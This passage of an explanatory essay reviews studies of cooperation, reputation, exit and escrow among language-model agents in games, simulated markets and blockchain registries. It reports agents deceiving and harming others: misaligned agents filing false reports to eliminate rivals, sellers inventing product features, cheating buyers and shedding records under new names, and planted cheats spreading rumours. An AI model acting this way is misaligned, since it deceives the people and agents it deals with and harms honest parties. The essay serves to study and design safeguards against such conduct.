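Variation between partners keeps choosiness worthwhile here, as it does in the model of McNamara and colleagues, but learning can supply that variation instead of mutation. Russell and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents over 5 million episodes, with b = 3 and c = 0.1. At those payoffs the variance has to exceed 1/15. The starting population in their main example had a variance of only 1/20, yet it split into a group that mostly cooperated and a group that mostly defected. Chance probably added the missing variance, because agents whose first attempts at cooperation happen to go well will cooperate more, while unlucky ones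 will give up.

Another simulation supports this explanation. Every agent began by cooperating exactly half the time, so there was no initial variance between agents. A group of cooperators still formed when agents made large adjustments after each episode, which gives luck more influence. But even in favourable conditions, some defectors remain, and an agent looking for a partner can still meet one.

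### Language models that cannot refuse a partner

A language model can reason about a game from a written description, so it does not need thousands of attempts to learn it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. It told each model to maximise its own points, then scaled the results from 0, the payoff when everyone defects, to 1, the payoff when everyone cooperates.

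In a single game, the models averaged 0.07. Playing repeatedly with the same partner raised the average to 0.59. When they got a new partner every round but could see what that partner had done in the last three rounds, the average was 0.32. Adding information about the players those partners had faced lowered it to 0.23. The margins of error are wide, at about 0.14 for the first two of the three multi-round settings, but the order fits the theory that retaliation requires meeting the same partner again.

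The models did respond to bad records, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. A good record therefore brought no advantage over having none, which left little incentive to build one.

The models in these games could not refuse a partner. A model that met a known defector could retaliate only by defecting too, and the defector still received another partner in the next round. *CoopEval* therefore shows how poorly retaliation works when partners change, even with shared records, but it does not test exit.

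Two other arrangements worked better: *contracts*, in which players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does, raised the average to 0.80, and *mediation* raised it to 0.70. A mediator is a program that makes moves for the players who delegate to it, under rules that everyone can see. It might cooperate for both players if both have delegated, and defect for a player whose partner has not. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned most. Cooperation then became almost complete with contracts, mediation or a fixed partner, but they could not make the same calculation for changing partners.

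Not all language models become less cooperative when partners change. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent with shuffled partners. The largest decrease among the models was Gemma's, from 93 to 88 per cent. Qwen cooperated in every round of both versions, and Phi's cooperation rose from 28 per cent with a fixed partner to 50 per cent with shuffled partners. A defector who moves from partner to partner could easily exploit an agent that cooperates whatever happens.

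### Language models that can cut ties

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026), agents decide whom to meet again. Each agent in the system, RepuNet, stores opinions about the others. After an encounter, the agent writes a short assessment of its partner, adds a score from −1 to 1, and decides whether to keep a link to that partner. It can also gossip to a third agent, which may then cut its own link to the agent they gossiped about.

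Ren and colleagues ran 20 agents on GPT-4o mini, a small model, in three situations. The first was a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, agents decided whether to join an inconvenient energy-saving programme that benefited everyone. In the third, one agent invested money with another, who could keep more than the agreed share. They repeated each simulation five times, with and without the parts of the system.

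| What agents could use | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Joining the programme | Honouring the investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Verdicts only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The verdicts accounted for most of the increase in cooperation. According to the paper's text, cooperation without them was below 20 per cent, but the table shows that this was true only when agents also had no gossip. Results with gossip alone also varied widely between runs.

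The comparison does not isolate the effect of cutting links, because agents without verdicts also formed links, although they chose them less carefully, and no version combined verdicts with fixed partners. It does show that these agents needed to form an explicit opinion of a partner before they could choose well. People seem to need less help, since in the largest of the network experiments described earlier, access to other players' records made no difference to how much people cooperated once they could change their ties.

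Gossip did little to protect a defector's next partner. In the energy-saving simulation, about 90 per cent of it was positive, so agents who had been let down seldom warned others. Defectors still became isolated in the networks that used RepuNet, but with so few warnings, they probably had to let down one partner after another first.

In another experiment, defectors may have kept nearly all their partners. Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, had eight agents play for 16 rounds. An agent could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give each neighbour 10 cents, and after each round it could reconsider one of its ties. When all eight agents ran on the same model, groups that cooperated gained ties, and groups running on the less cooperative Gemma3 lost them. In other groups, the researchers mixed four models, including Phi3, which cooperated only about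 30 per cent of the time. In one kind of mixed network, the agents settled at an average of 6.5 ties each, or 26 of the 28 possible ties, so very few agents can have been refusing to deal with Phi3. This resembles the human experiment in which cooperators had little reason to cut off a defector as long as they could keep all their other partners.

Fardnia and colleagues also found that agents told to maximise their own wealth cooperated 89 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for agents given neutral instructions. That would make sense if cooperating helped an agent keep profitable ties. But every version of the experiment allowed ties to change, so the instructions might have had the same effect in a fixed network.

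### A market with defectors added in stages

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared link-cutting, costly punishment and mediation in a simulated market. Eighteen agents, all running on the language model DeepSeek-V3, traded three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could produce only one of the goods, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gained 3 from every unit it consumed of the other two. An agent that made two units and swapped each for a unit of another good therefore netted 6 − 2 = 4, while an agent that did not trade gained nothing. Ng and Shen told the agents that they owed each other no loyalty and should maximise their own total.

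One agent proposed a swap, and the other could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Each agent started with seven to nine neighbours and could trade only with its neighbours. It could see its history with each partner and send private or public messages. After round 50, Ng and Shen added four agents programmed to cheat in every trade. They added four more after round 100 and another eight after round 150, after which 16 of the 34 agents were cheats.

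They ran this market under eight sets of rules. In the simplest, agents had only their messages and memories. The others each added something:

- Mediation let agents hand a trade to a neutral program. If both did so, neither could cheat.
- Link-cutting let agents drop a neighbour and ask for new ones, with the help of public scores based on how often each agent had cheated. A separate version had the scores without the link-cutting.
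- Costly punishment let an agent spend 1 to take 3 from any other agent, anonymously.
- A regulator fined agents that cheated too often or did too little, and suspended persistent offenders for three rounds.
- A court charged 1 to hear a complaint, took 5 from a guilty agent and gave the victim 3.
- Contracts set a penalty of 6 for failing to deliver.

The table gives the average gain of an honest agent, added up over the rounds in each stage.

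| Rules | No cheats | 4 cheats | 8 cheats | 16 cheats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 388 | 402 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Link-cutting with public scores | 339 | 342 | 335 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator | 318 | 316 | 336 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 310 | 298 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 285 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public scores only | 283 | 306 | 259 | 256 | 1,105 |
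| Court | 206 | 242 | 214 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly punishment | 189 | 175 | 161 | 160 | 685 |

### Why costly punishment came last

Agents who could punish did badly even before programmed cheats joined the market. In the first 50 rounds they gained 189 each, compared with 318 in the market with only messages. Ng and Shen blame free-riding, with each agent leaving punishment to others. But if nobody had punished anyone, this market should have done about as well as the one with only messages. More likely, the original 18 agents fined one another, or traded less because they could be fined. Each unit an agent spent on punishment also took three from the target, so four units were lost in total.

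The fall after the cheats arrived was comparatively small, from 189 to 160. Most of the damage from costly punishment in this market therefore did not depend on whether it deterred outsiders. Students in the feuding experiment also lost money by fining each other, but the option to punish at least raised contributions there.

### What link-cutting added

Link-cutting seems to have protected honest agents from the cheats. Their gains hardly changed as the number of cheats rose from 0 to 16, while the gains of agents that could only send messages fell by 11 per cent. The gap between the two markets grew from 21 to 53.

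However, agents could reject a trade under any of the rules, so a victim could refuse to deal with a cheat again even in the market with only messages. The comparison is therefore not between markets with and without exit. Link-cutting also gave the victim a chance to replace the cheat with someone better. In the terms used for human networks, it added new ties as well as removing old ones.

Link-cutting also came with public scores, but these are unlikely to explain its success. Agents who had the scores but could not change neighbours gained only 1,105, less than agents without scores. Those who could also change neighbours gained 247 more, a larger difference than the 143 by which link-cutting beat messages alone. Ng and Shen modelled this rule on RepuNet, where cooperation rose from 19 to 85 per cent between simulations by Ren and colleagues. Those simulations differed in whether agents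 had verdicts and gossip as well as in whether they could cut links, though Ng and Shen attribute the rise to cutting links.

Ng and Shen ran each set of rules only once, so some of these differences may be luck. When they later repeated the mediated market with cheats that used a language model and had instructions to do harm, the honest agents gained 1,773, which was 217 more than before. They think these cheats accidentally helped by providing more opportunities to trade. Whatever the reason, the change is larger than the gap between link-cutting and either mediation or messages only, so the ranking of those three is uncertain. Costly punishment fell 524 short of messages only, which is harder to put down to chance, but agents using another language model might punish more sensibly.

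### Mediation compared with exit

Agents used the mediator for 58 per cent of their trades, and Ng and Shen report no cheating in the other trades. Honest agents gained more as the number of cheats increased, which is strange because cheats had nothing to offer them. The honest agents may still have been learning when to use the mediator.

Mediation protects agents in cases where exit does not. An agent that relies on its own experience has to be cheated once before it knows whom to avoid, so a cheating newcomer with eight neighbours may exploit all eight. If they all insist on the mediator, the newcomer gains nothing from any of them. This works even if nobody knows the newcomer is a cheat, so the neighbours don't need to warn one another.

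But a mediator needs control over what both sides deliver. The simulated mediator charged nothing, made no mistakes and could hand over the goods itself. The wholesaler could ask a third party to hold her payment until the cloth arrived, but that person would have to be able to tell good cloth from bad, and she would have to pay him and trust him not to take a bribe from the supplier.

Enforcement can also discourage trade. Contracts worked best in *CoopEval*, but agents in this market made only 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 with messages alone. They rejected or ignored many proposed contracts, and broke 21 per cent of those that came due. In *CoopEval*, each player proposed a contract and the players then voted for one, whereas agents in the market had to negotiate a new contract for each trade.

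Ng and Shen then tried to defeat mediation by rewriting the cheats' instructions. The most harmful of six versions reduced honest agents' gains by 13 per cent. These cheats mentioned a real trade between two honest agents, then told one of them that its partner was saving the best terms for another agent. The agent could check that the trade had happened, but not whether the claim about its partner was true. The cheats also sent hundreds of tempting offers to waste the others' time. In the first 50 rounds after these cheats entered, honest agents made 1,367 trades with each other, compared with 1,912 when the cheats followed the simpler program.

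The rumours exploit partner choice, because an agent that believes it is getting second-best terms has a reason to look elsewhere even though its partner has kept every promise. Ng and Shen did not test this attack in the market with link-cutting, where a suspicious agent could even remove an honest neighbour.

### Buyers who do not leave

Exit can discipline a seller only if buyers use it. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tested this in a market for *credence goods*, services whose quality buyers find hard to judge even afterwards. A car owner, for example, may not know whether her car needed the repair she paid for.

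In each market, four sellers and four buyers, all running on GPT-5.1, met for 16 rounds. A buyer had either a small problem or a big one, with equal probability, and gained 10 if the seller solved it. A cheap treatment solved only small problems, and an expensive one solved both. The seller knew which treatment the buyer needed, but could provide the cheap one and charge for the expensive one. In every round, buyers saw all the prices and chose a seller, or stayed out and received 1.6. Buyers could recognise each seller from one round to the next in only some of the markets.

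A buyer who always gets the cheap treatment has her problem solved half the time, which is worth 5 on average. If she pays 4 for it, she nets 1 and would do better to stay out. When Erlei and Meub told sellers to care only about their own payoff, nearly all of them intended to cheat by giving the cheap treatment, but buyers kept coming. Buyers considered whether prices had fallen, not the sellers' incentives. Those who could recognise sellers gained 55 as a group over the 16 rounds, but would have had 102 if they had all stayed out.

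Buyers gained 160 when they could not recognise sellers but made a large loss when they could, partly because prices were higher. This happened even though recognising a dishonest seller should help a buyer avoid him. When sellers were not told what to aim for, buyers did better with identifiable sellers, gaining 184 compared with 103 with anonymous ones. Sellers also cheated somewhat less when buyers could recognise them, though they still cheated often.

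The sellers' instructions mattered more than anything the buyers did. Sellers told to care about fairness, or about the buyer's payoff as well as their own, rarely left a big problem unsolved. An outside option worth 1.6 in every round was not enough to protect these buyers, because they did not compare it with what they were getting. They also gave dishonest sellers no reason to treat the next buyer better.

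People can misjudge their partners too. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) found that people choosing between humans and language models came to prefer the models, but this depended on learning which kind of partner had treated them well. In related experiments with 675 people, bots were more trustworthy than the human players. When participants did not know which partners were bots, however, they did not choose the bots more often, and they credited humans with some of the bots' good behaviour. Competition does little to benefit a trustworthy partner if choosers credit its rivals with its good behaviour.

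### Getting rid of rivals by false report

In the market with a court, agents paid a fine for filing false complaints. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, examined what happens without such a penalty. They gave groups of language-model agents rules of conduct and let any agent report another for breaking them. In the simplest version, a single report permanently removed the accused agent.

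Half the agents in each group were *misaligned*, meaning that they did not act as their designers intended. To create some of them, Ye and Steinhardt gave a model extra training on bad medical advice and insecure code. This training was unrelated to the simulations, but earlier research had found that such training makes a model behave badly in other ways too. The remaining agents came from the same model, with extra training on good advice and secure code.

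The misaligned agents broke the rules more often, as expected. They also reported innocent competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. In two of the three simulated settings, one with agents advertising products and one with rival chatbots, the groups lost their well-behaved members almost as fast as the misaligned ones. Some of the misaligned agents, but none of the well-behaved ones, wrote in their reasoning that a report was a way to eliminate a competitor.

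In the third setting, agents fished from a shared lake, and the misaligned agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt explain the difference by what an agent gains from a removal. An advertiser loses votes to every rival, honest or not, so it benefits when any of them is removed, like a member of Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's cartel. In the lake, only agents who take too many fish do serious harm, and they harm the misaligned agents too. But self-interest did not reliably prevent false reports even at the lake, where agents instructed to win at all costs also filed many of them.

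Private exit is harder to abuse than reporting, because a wholesaler who drops an honest supplier out of spite loses a good supplier. An advertiser who files a false report loses nothing and takes away all of its rival's business.

Ye and Steinhardt then tried to make reporting safer. They kept a reliability score for every agent, based on its conduct over time, instead of judging each report by itself. False reports lowered the score, and repeated ones lowered it by increasing amounts, so an occasional mistake did an honest agent little harm, while an agent that kept making false accusations became easier to remove. No design was best in every setting, but the best one overall wrongly removed about half as many well-behaved agents as the simplest rule did, while removing the same share of misaligned agents.

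## Refusing to deal in open networks of AI agents

In an open network, unlike in these simulations, an agent that lost its partners could come back under another name, because anyone can create an agent, name it and offer its services to strangers. Developers are already building such networks, in which one agent can pay another to research a question, write code or place a trade.

### When to accept a stranger

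Consider a helpful agent, one that cooperates in every deal it accepts. It never cheats back or pays to punish, so its only protection is to choose its deals. In the donation game, accepting a stranger gives it b − c if the stranger cooperates and −c if not. If the stranger cooperates with probability p, the average is pb − c. If the agent would get v by declining, it should accept when pb − c is greater than v, or

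p > (c + v)/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent that would otherwise get nothing should accept any partner with a better than one in three chance of cooperating. If it could earn 1 elsewhere, that chance should be better than two in three. If it could earn 2, as much as a cooperative partner would give it, it should refuse any stranger that might cheat. Agents with good alternatives should therefore refuse many strangers, and cheats will deal mostly with agents that have no alternatives.

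The bar is lower if a good first deal leads to others. Suppose a cooperative stranger would stay for n deals, while a defector cheats in the first and the agent then leaves. Compared with declining, a cooperator is worth n(b − c − v) more and a defector c + v less, so the agent should accept when p exceeds

(c + v)/(c + v + n(b − c − v)).

For five deals, this is 1/11 if v is 0 and 2/7 if v is 1. So an agent that is able to leave can take chances on strangers it would have to refuse if there were only one deal. The calculation fails if a cheat behaves well until a larger deal comes along.

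### Where the estimate comes from

An agent can estimate p from its own experience, from other agents' reports, or from facts it can verify. If it starts by treating every value of p as equally likely, then after n deals with a partner, s of them cooperative, its estimate should be (s + 1)/(n + 2). The estimate is 1/2 for a stranger, 1/3 after one bad deal and 3/4 after two good ones. If v is 0 and the agent considers only the next deal, it will accept strangers and drop any that cheats the first time, much like out-for-tat. If v is 1, it will refuse every stranger and never get the experience that could change its estimate.

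Other agents' reports can fill this gap. Suppose half of all strangers always cooperate and the rest never do, and that 80 per cent of the cooperators and 20 per cent of the defectors have good ratings. A good rating then raises p from 0.5 to 0.8, enough to meet the threshold even if v is 1. But if every defector can buy a good rating, p for a well-rated stranger is only 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, which is slightly lower than if the rating were unknown.

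Reports also have to be available often enough. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites Nowak and Sigmund's result that reputation can sustain cooperation only if the chance of knowing a partner's reputation is greater than c/b, which is 1/3 here.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes that an agent's identity should link its operator, its model or software version, its authority over a wallet, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour. Other agents could verify these facts to learn whose record is relevant, though not whether the agent will cooperate.

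Language models can also give weight to meaningless information. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes experiments in which models generally cooperated more when a score indicated that their partner tended to make similar decisions. It made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful test or was arbitrary. A cheat that could supply its own score could easily gain trust.

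### New names and newcomers' dues

Whitewashing means shedding a bad record by taking a new identity. To do this, a cloth supplier would need new premises and customers who had never seen his face, but a software agent needs only a new name and account.

Friedman and Resnick analysed the problem in 2001 and found, in Hu and colleagues' summary, that when newcomers can enter freely, no equilibrium does better than one in which they pay dues, for example by putting up with poor treatment at first. Established players cannot tell an honest newcomer from a cheat who has just changed its name, so they must treat both alike. The trust-building phase places a similar burden on players, but they must go through it with every partner, whereas in a network with public records they need to pay dues only once.

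The necessary dues depend on how long honest agents keep their names. Suppose an honest agent pays D to join and then makes n deals, earning 2 from each. It averages 2 − D/n per deal. A whitewasher earns 3 per deal but has to pay D every time, which leaves 3 − D. Honesty is more profitable when

D > n/(n − 1).

If honest agents make 20 deals, D has to be just over 1.05, and they lose about 0.05 per deal. If they make only two, D has to be over 2, which takes half their earnings. The dues have to be higher still if news of cheating spreads slowly. If honest agents make n deals and a cheat can make k deals before others learn that it cheats, D has to exceed kn/(n − k). With k = 3 and n = 20, that is about 3.5.

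### Deposits, small trades and verified owners

A *deposit* is the cheapest form of dues for honest agents, because they get it back. If an agent gains 1 by cheating and loses its deposit half the time, any deposit above 2 will deter cheating. But someone has to judge whether cheating occurred. If the judge wrongly rules against an honest agent in one deal out of 20, a deposit of 2 costs that agent 0.1 per deal on average. Deposits also exclude honest newcomers who have no money to put down.

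*Small first trades* need neither a judge nor money. Instead, the newcomer earns less at first, as a new supplier does when customers place only trial orders. This works less well for software, because an agent can complete hundreds of tiny trades in a few hours, some of them with its own copies, and then cheat in one large trade. Hu and colleagues call this "speed washing". Counting past trades is therefore not enough, and each new trade has to stay small compared with what the agent would lose by giving up its name.

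With *verified principals*, an agent has to show which person or company it acts for. If a new agent inherits its owner's record, the owner can't escape a bad record by changing the agent's name, and an honest owner has to prove their identity only once. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* that Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, was joining a project to build a lasting identity system for this purpose. However, verified owners lose their anonymity, and a first-time owner still has no record.

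Some identity schemes let agents verify names but don't make new names hard to get. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes an open specification, still in draft in November 2026, that ties an agent's name to an internet domain and a certificate. Other agents can then check who controls the name, but a cheat can get a new one by buying a second domain for a few dollars.

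*AgentValve* (2026) instead limits what fake identities can gain. Honest agents extend a limited amount of trust to others, and a cheat cannot increase the total by inventing more identities that vouch for one another. If honest agents have extended 100 units of credit to a cheat and everyone it vouches for, a thousand fake identities must share the same 100. This limits the loss without charging every newcomer, though a newcomer whom nobody trusts still gets no credit.

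### A public registry of agents and ratings

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single organisation controls. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. One registry lists agents and another stores ratings of them. A third, for independent checks of their work, was not yet running in May. *ERC-8004* lets agents register without listing any method for establishing trust, in which case they are using the registry only so that others can find them.

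Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no link to a description | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Agents with a valid description and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
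| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

An inactive registration is not necessarily fraudulent. Some companies register identities in bulk and hand them out, and Xiong and colleagues consider it legitimate to reserve a name before using it. Even so, the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many partners an agent could choose from.

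The ratings are a more serious problem. On BNB Smart Chain, just 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 ratings. Xiong and colleagues flagged groups of reviewers whose accounts had received their first money, directly or through other accounts, from the same source. A shared source does not prove that reviewers are connected, because one company's account might fund many unrelated customers. But the largest flagged groups also worked through long lists of agents, giving similar scores under the same labels, which suggests a program rather than independent customers.

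These reviewers raised some agents' scores and lowered others. On Ethereum, when an agent also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones typically lowered its score by 11 points. On BNB Smart Chain, removing them raised the typical score by 9 points.

Manipulating a score is also cheap. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. Submitting a rating costs about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and a quarter of a cent on Base. One top rating can lift the typical rated agent's average above 90 out of 100. The registry also accepts numbers far outside that range. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

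Better arithmetic, such as using the median, can stop the crudest of these attacks but not all of them. Hu and colleagues cite a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no useful scoring rule is safe from invented raters if it treats all names alike. An attacker can copy the whole network of ratings under false names, and the rule must then give the copies the same scores as the originals.

Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a real payment or task, and limiting the influence of reviewers funded by the same source. A cheat could still pay itself for a fake job, so they also want influencing a score to become more expensive as the stakes rise. A contributor to the forum discussion *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* worries that requiring verifiable interactions would drive away some of the few genuine participants.

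The registry has grown since May, although counts differ. In October 2026, ASPERN, a data service, counted 941,317 registrations, of which 22 per cent had a readable description. Lehmann (2026), in *AI Agents in the Ethereum Ecosystem (ERC-8004)*, gives a running total of 1,172,447. ASPERN also found that 59 per cent of the addresses that had ever made an agent payment paid only once. The figure does not distinguish users who left from users who came back under a new address.

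New standards are still at an early stage. Under one Ethereum proposal, outside providers would check an agent's code, website and wallet and give the agent a risk score. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* reports two more drafts from October, one on how agents can make group decisions.

None of these data show an agent refusing to deal with another. Xiong and colleagues did not try to establish whether the ratings affected who dealt with whom or caused any losses. Their results show only that an agent would gain little protection by refusing partners with low scores.

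### When the agent behind a name changes

Even accurate ratings may describe an agent that has since changed. Hu and colleagues point out that an AI agent consists of a model, a prompt, tools, a memory and the software that connects them. The operator can replace any of these while the name, wallet and rating stay the same.

Open networks of AI agents allow three kinds of reputation laundering. An operator can put a worse model behind a trusted name, or drop a name with a bad record and start again under a new one. Someone else can train an imitation on a trusted agent's answers, then change the imitation and still benefit from its resemblance to the original.

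Hu and colleagues also argue that an agent cannot learn anything lasting from bad ratings, because the model's internal settings stay fixed while it is in use and the operator can erase its memory. They conclude that reputation, which punishes agents after the fact, is unsuited to governing them. They would rather restrict and monitor agents' actions as they happen.

Their argument is stronger against deterrence than against refusal. A helpful agent that declines a deal is safe from that partner whether or not the partner learns anything. The agent does need past behaviour to predict future behaviour, but the prediction can be fairly poor. Suppose a partner's record implies that it cooperates 99 per cent of the time, and there is a probability x that its operator has replaced it with an agent that always cheats. Then p, the probability that it cooperates, is 0.99(1 − x), which stays above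 two in three until x reaches about a third. But in a risky deal where c is 98 and b is 100, p must exceed 0.98 even with no outside option, so a 1 per cent chance of a switch is almost enough to rule the deal out.

There is also some evidence that penalties can influence language models. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated agents that wrote product listings. Under competitive pressure, models invented product features in 63 to 80 per cent of listings despite an instruction to be honest. They invented far less when false claims lost them sales and a note then prompted them to reconsider their behaviour. Telling them the reputation rule in advance did not produce the same self-correction. So an agent may respond to a bad rating, but only if its operator lets it see and remember the loss.

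### Holding the operator responsible

If ratings, fines and lawsuits apply to the person or company that runs an agent, putting a new model behind a trusted name does not help that operator escape them. Similarly, customers still hold a company responsible after it replaces its staff.

Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's commercial services, whose operators can be identified and penalised. They expect it to become harder as agents hire other agents, because the person who takes the blame may have had little control over what happened. Some agents may eventually have no responsible owner, such as those that other agents create or that keep running after their owners abandon them. They cite blockchain agents that already control their own wallets.

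But a helpful agent can refuse to deal with any agent that has no identifiable operator, or require a deposit first, without settling who is legally responsible. Hu and colleagues concede that large enough deposits could make false identities unprofitable, although they regard this as economic regulation, not reputation. They also discuss a proposal by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib to let AI systems run human-owned companies, so that there is always an owner to hold liable. An operator could still abandon one company and start another, but this is slower and more expensive than opening a new account.

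Hu and colleagues' remedy includes tying a record to a specific combination of model, prompt, tools and memory, and resetting it whenever one of these changes. This would prevent a secret switch, but it would also make an honest agent a newcomer again after every update. In the earlier example, the dues need to be only about 0.05 per deal if an agent keeps its record for 20 deals, but 0.25 if updates reset the record every five deals. An operator might therefore delay a security fix to preserve a good rating.

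### Cheating before leaving

A seller has no use for a good record after its last deal. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, cite a study of eBay in which negative feedback about sellers rose by 44 per cent before they left the site.

To see whether AI sellers would do the same, Lei and colleagues simulated ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds, all running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A good product cost 4 to make, sold for 8 and was worth 12 to a buyer. A poor one cost 2, sold for 3 and was worth 4. A seller that sold a poor product as a good one earned 6 instead of 4, and the buyer lost 4.

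In every round, the researchers asked each seller to imagine that the market was about to close and erase the seller's reputation. Every time, all the sellers said they would switch to poor quality instead of remaining honest. However, the question allowed only these two answers, and the sellers' instructions made profit their sole objective. The question also measured what the sellers planned for an imagined last round, not what they did in the real one.

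The sellers' actual conduct was less extreme. In the main comparison, about 13 per cent of the products sold were poor ones advertised as good, though sellers' written reasoning turned more towards deception in the last three rounds. Sellers could also return to the market with a clean record. They chose to do so 63 per cent of the time when asked to imagine that they had many bad reviews, and in the market itself the ten sellers did so about 11 times per run.

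The buyers bought everything on offer, and a bad rating never lost a seller a sale, so sellers had little reason to behave better. Lei and colleagues work out what would happen if buyers refused any product on which they expected to lose. Buyers who expected deception would buy only products advertised as poor, and each side would gain 1 per trade instead of the 4 it would gain from an honest trade in good products. Refusal would protect the buyers but also shut out honest sellers of good products.

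A deposit can prevent this. In a second version of the market, sellers could stake 8 on the claim that a product was good, and a buyer who had received a poor one could pay 1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake. A cheat who is challenged makes 6 − 8 = −2, so cheating is less profitable than honesty if buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims. In the simulation, false sales fell from 46 to 14 per run, buyers' gains nearly doubled, and sellers' profits rose by about a third. A deposit still works in the last round because the seller loses it as part of the same deal. Deposits had less effect when the researchers told sellers about a price war, reducing false sales from 10 to 8 per run.

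### Who loses when agents refuse

Refusing strangers is often sensible for one agent but wasteful overall. Suppose 60 per cent of newcomers are honest and an established agent can earn 1 elsewhere. Accepting a newcomer would earn it 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 on average, so it should refuse. But an honest newcomer would have earned 2. If newcomers have no alternatives, the established agent and the honest newcomers together would gain 0.8 + 0.6 × 2 = 2 per deal, twice what they get if it refuses. If it refuses, nobody learns which newcomers are honest, either. An agent that takes the risk gives everyone else this information, so each would prefer that another agent went first.

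False accusations are another danger. If agents automatically refuse anyone with a score below 90, a rival could shut out an honest seller on Base with false reports for a fraction of a cent. In the simulated groups described earlier, some agents reported innocent competitors without being told to.

Mistaken complaints can lower an honest seller's reputation. Suppose reputation runs from 0 to 1, and each round it recovers a tenth of its distance from 1 and falls by half the share of buyers who complain. An honest seller about whom 6 per cent of buyers mistakenly complain will settle at 0.7, or 3.5 stars out of five. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues ignore complaints up to a level slightly above the usual rate of mistakes, about 7.5 per cent in their simulation. The honest seller then keeps all five stars, while a seller with a complaint rate of 20 per cent still loses some. Platforms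 can estimate the usual rate of mistakes from the sellers with the fewest complaints, but only if nearly honest sellers are the largest group in the market.

Refusals are more damaging when many agents make the same mistake. Suppose each of 20 buyers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging an honest seller to be a cheat. If they judge independently, an average of two will refuse to deal with him, and the chance that all 20 will is practically zero. If all 20 run on the same model and read the same information, they may all reach the same verdict. The average number of refusals is still two, but the seller now has up to a 10 per cent chance of losing every customer. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index of AI agents in which most relied on just three families of models. Buyers that use different models could also all refuse a seller if they trust the same public score.

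This would be ostracism without a vote or agreement, which matters in competition law. A single firm can usually choose whom to deal with, although the law may limit a dominant firm's freedom to refuse. An agreement among competitors to refuse someone is legally riskier. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a buying cooperative had expelled one of its members, an office-supply retailer. The US Supreme Court held that such an expulsion is not automatically illegal unless the cooperative has market power or controls something rivals need to compete.

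By this standard, a blacklist shared by the main buyers in a trade carries more legal risk than separate decisions by agents to leave after a bad experience. Copies of one model are harder to classify because their owners may never have agreed on anything, yet all relied on judgement supplied by one company.

### When escrow makes refusal unnecessary

In *escrow*, a third party holds the payment until the other side has delivered. If a stranger fails to deliver, the helpful agent gets c back and loses only the fee, f, and the chance to earn v elsewhere. It should then accept when p exceeds

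(v + f)/(b − c).

With a fee of 0.1, escrow lowers the minimum p at which a deal is worthwhile from 1/3 to 0.05 for an agent with no alternatives, but only from 0.67 to 0.55 for one that could earn 1 elsewhere. Its larger effect is to raise p itself, because a selfish stranger now gets 2 by delivering and 0 by not delivering, so it delivers. The agent no longer needs to know the stranger's record, and the stranger has no bad record to escape by changing its name. Honest newcomers can trade immediately, and the cheat's next partner is also safe if that partner uses escrow.

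Tewolde and colleagues proved that repeated play, reputation, mediation and contracts can all, in theory, sustain an outcome that every player prefers to the one without cooperation. In tests, however, language models did worse with reputation than with the other three. Tewolde suggests that the models may find it easier to decide whether to sign a contract or delegate to a mediator than to interpret a partner's history. In the reputation tests, the models expressed uncertainty about other players far more often in their written reasoning.

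Some agents already use escrow. ASPERN counted 29,784 escrow arrangements between agents on Cardano, another blockchain, since June 2025. All but 164 had closed, but the count doesn't show whether the right side got the money.

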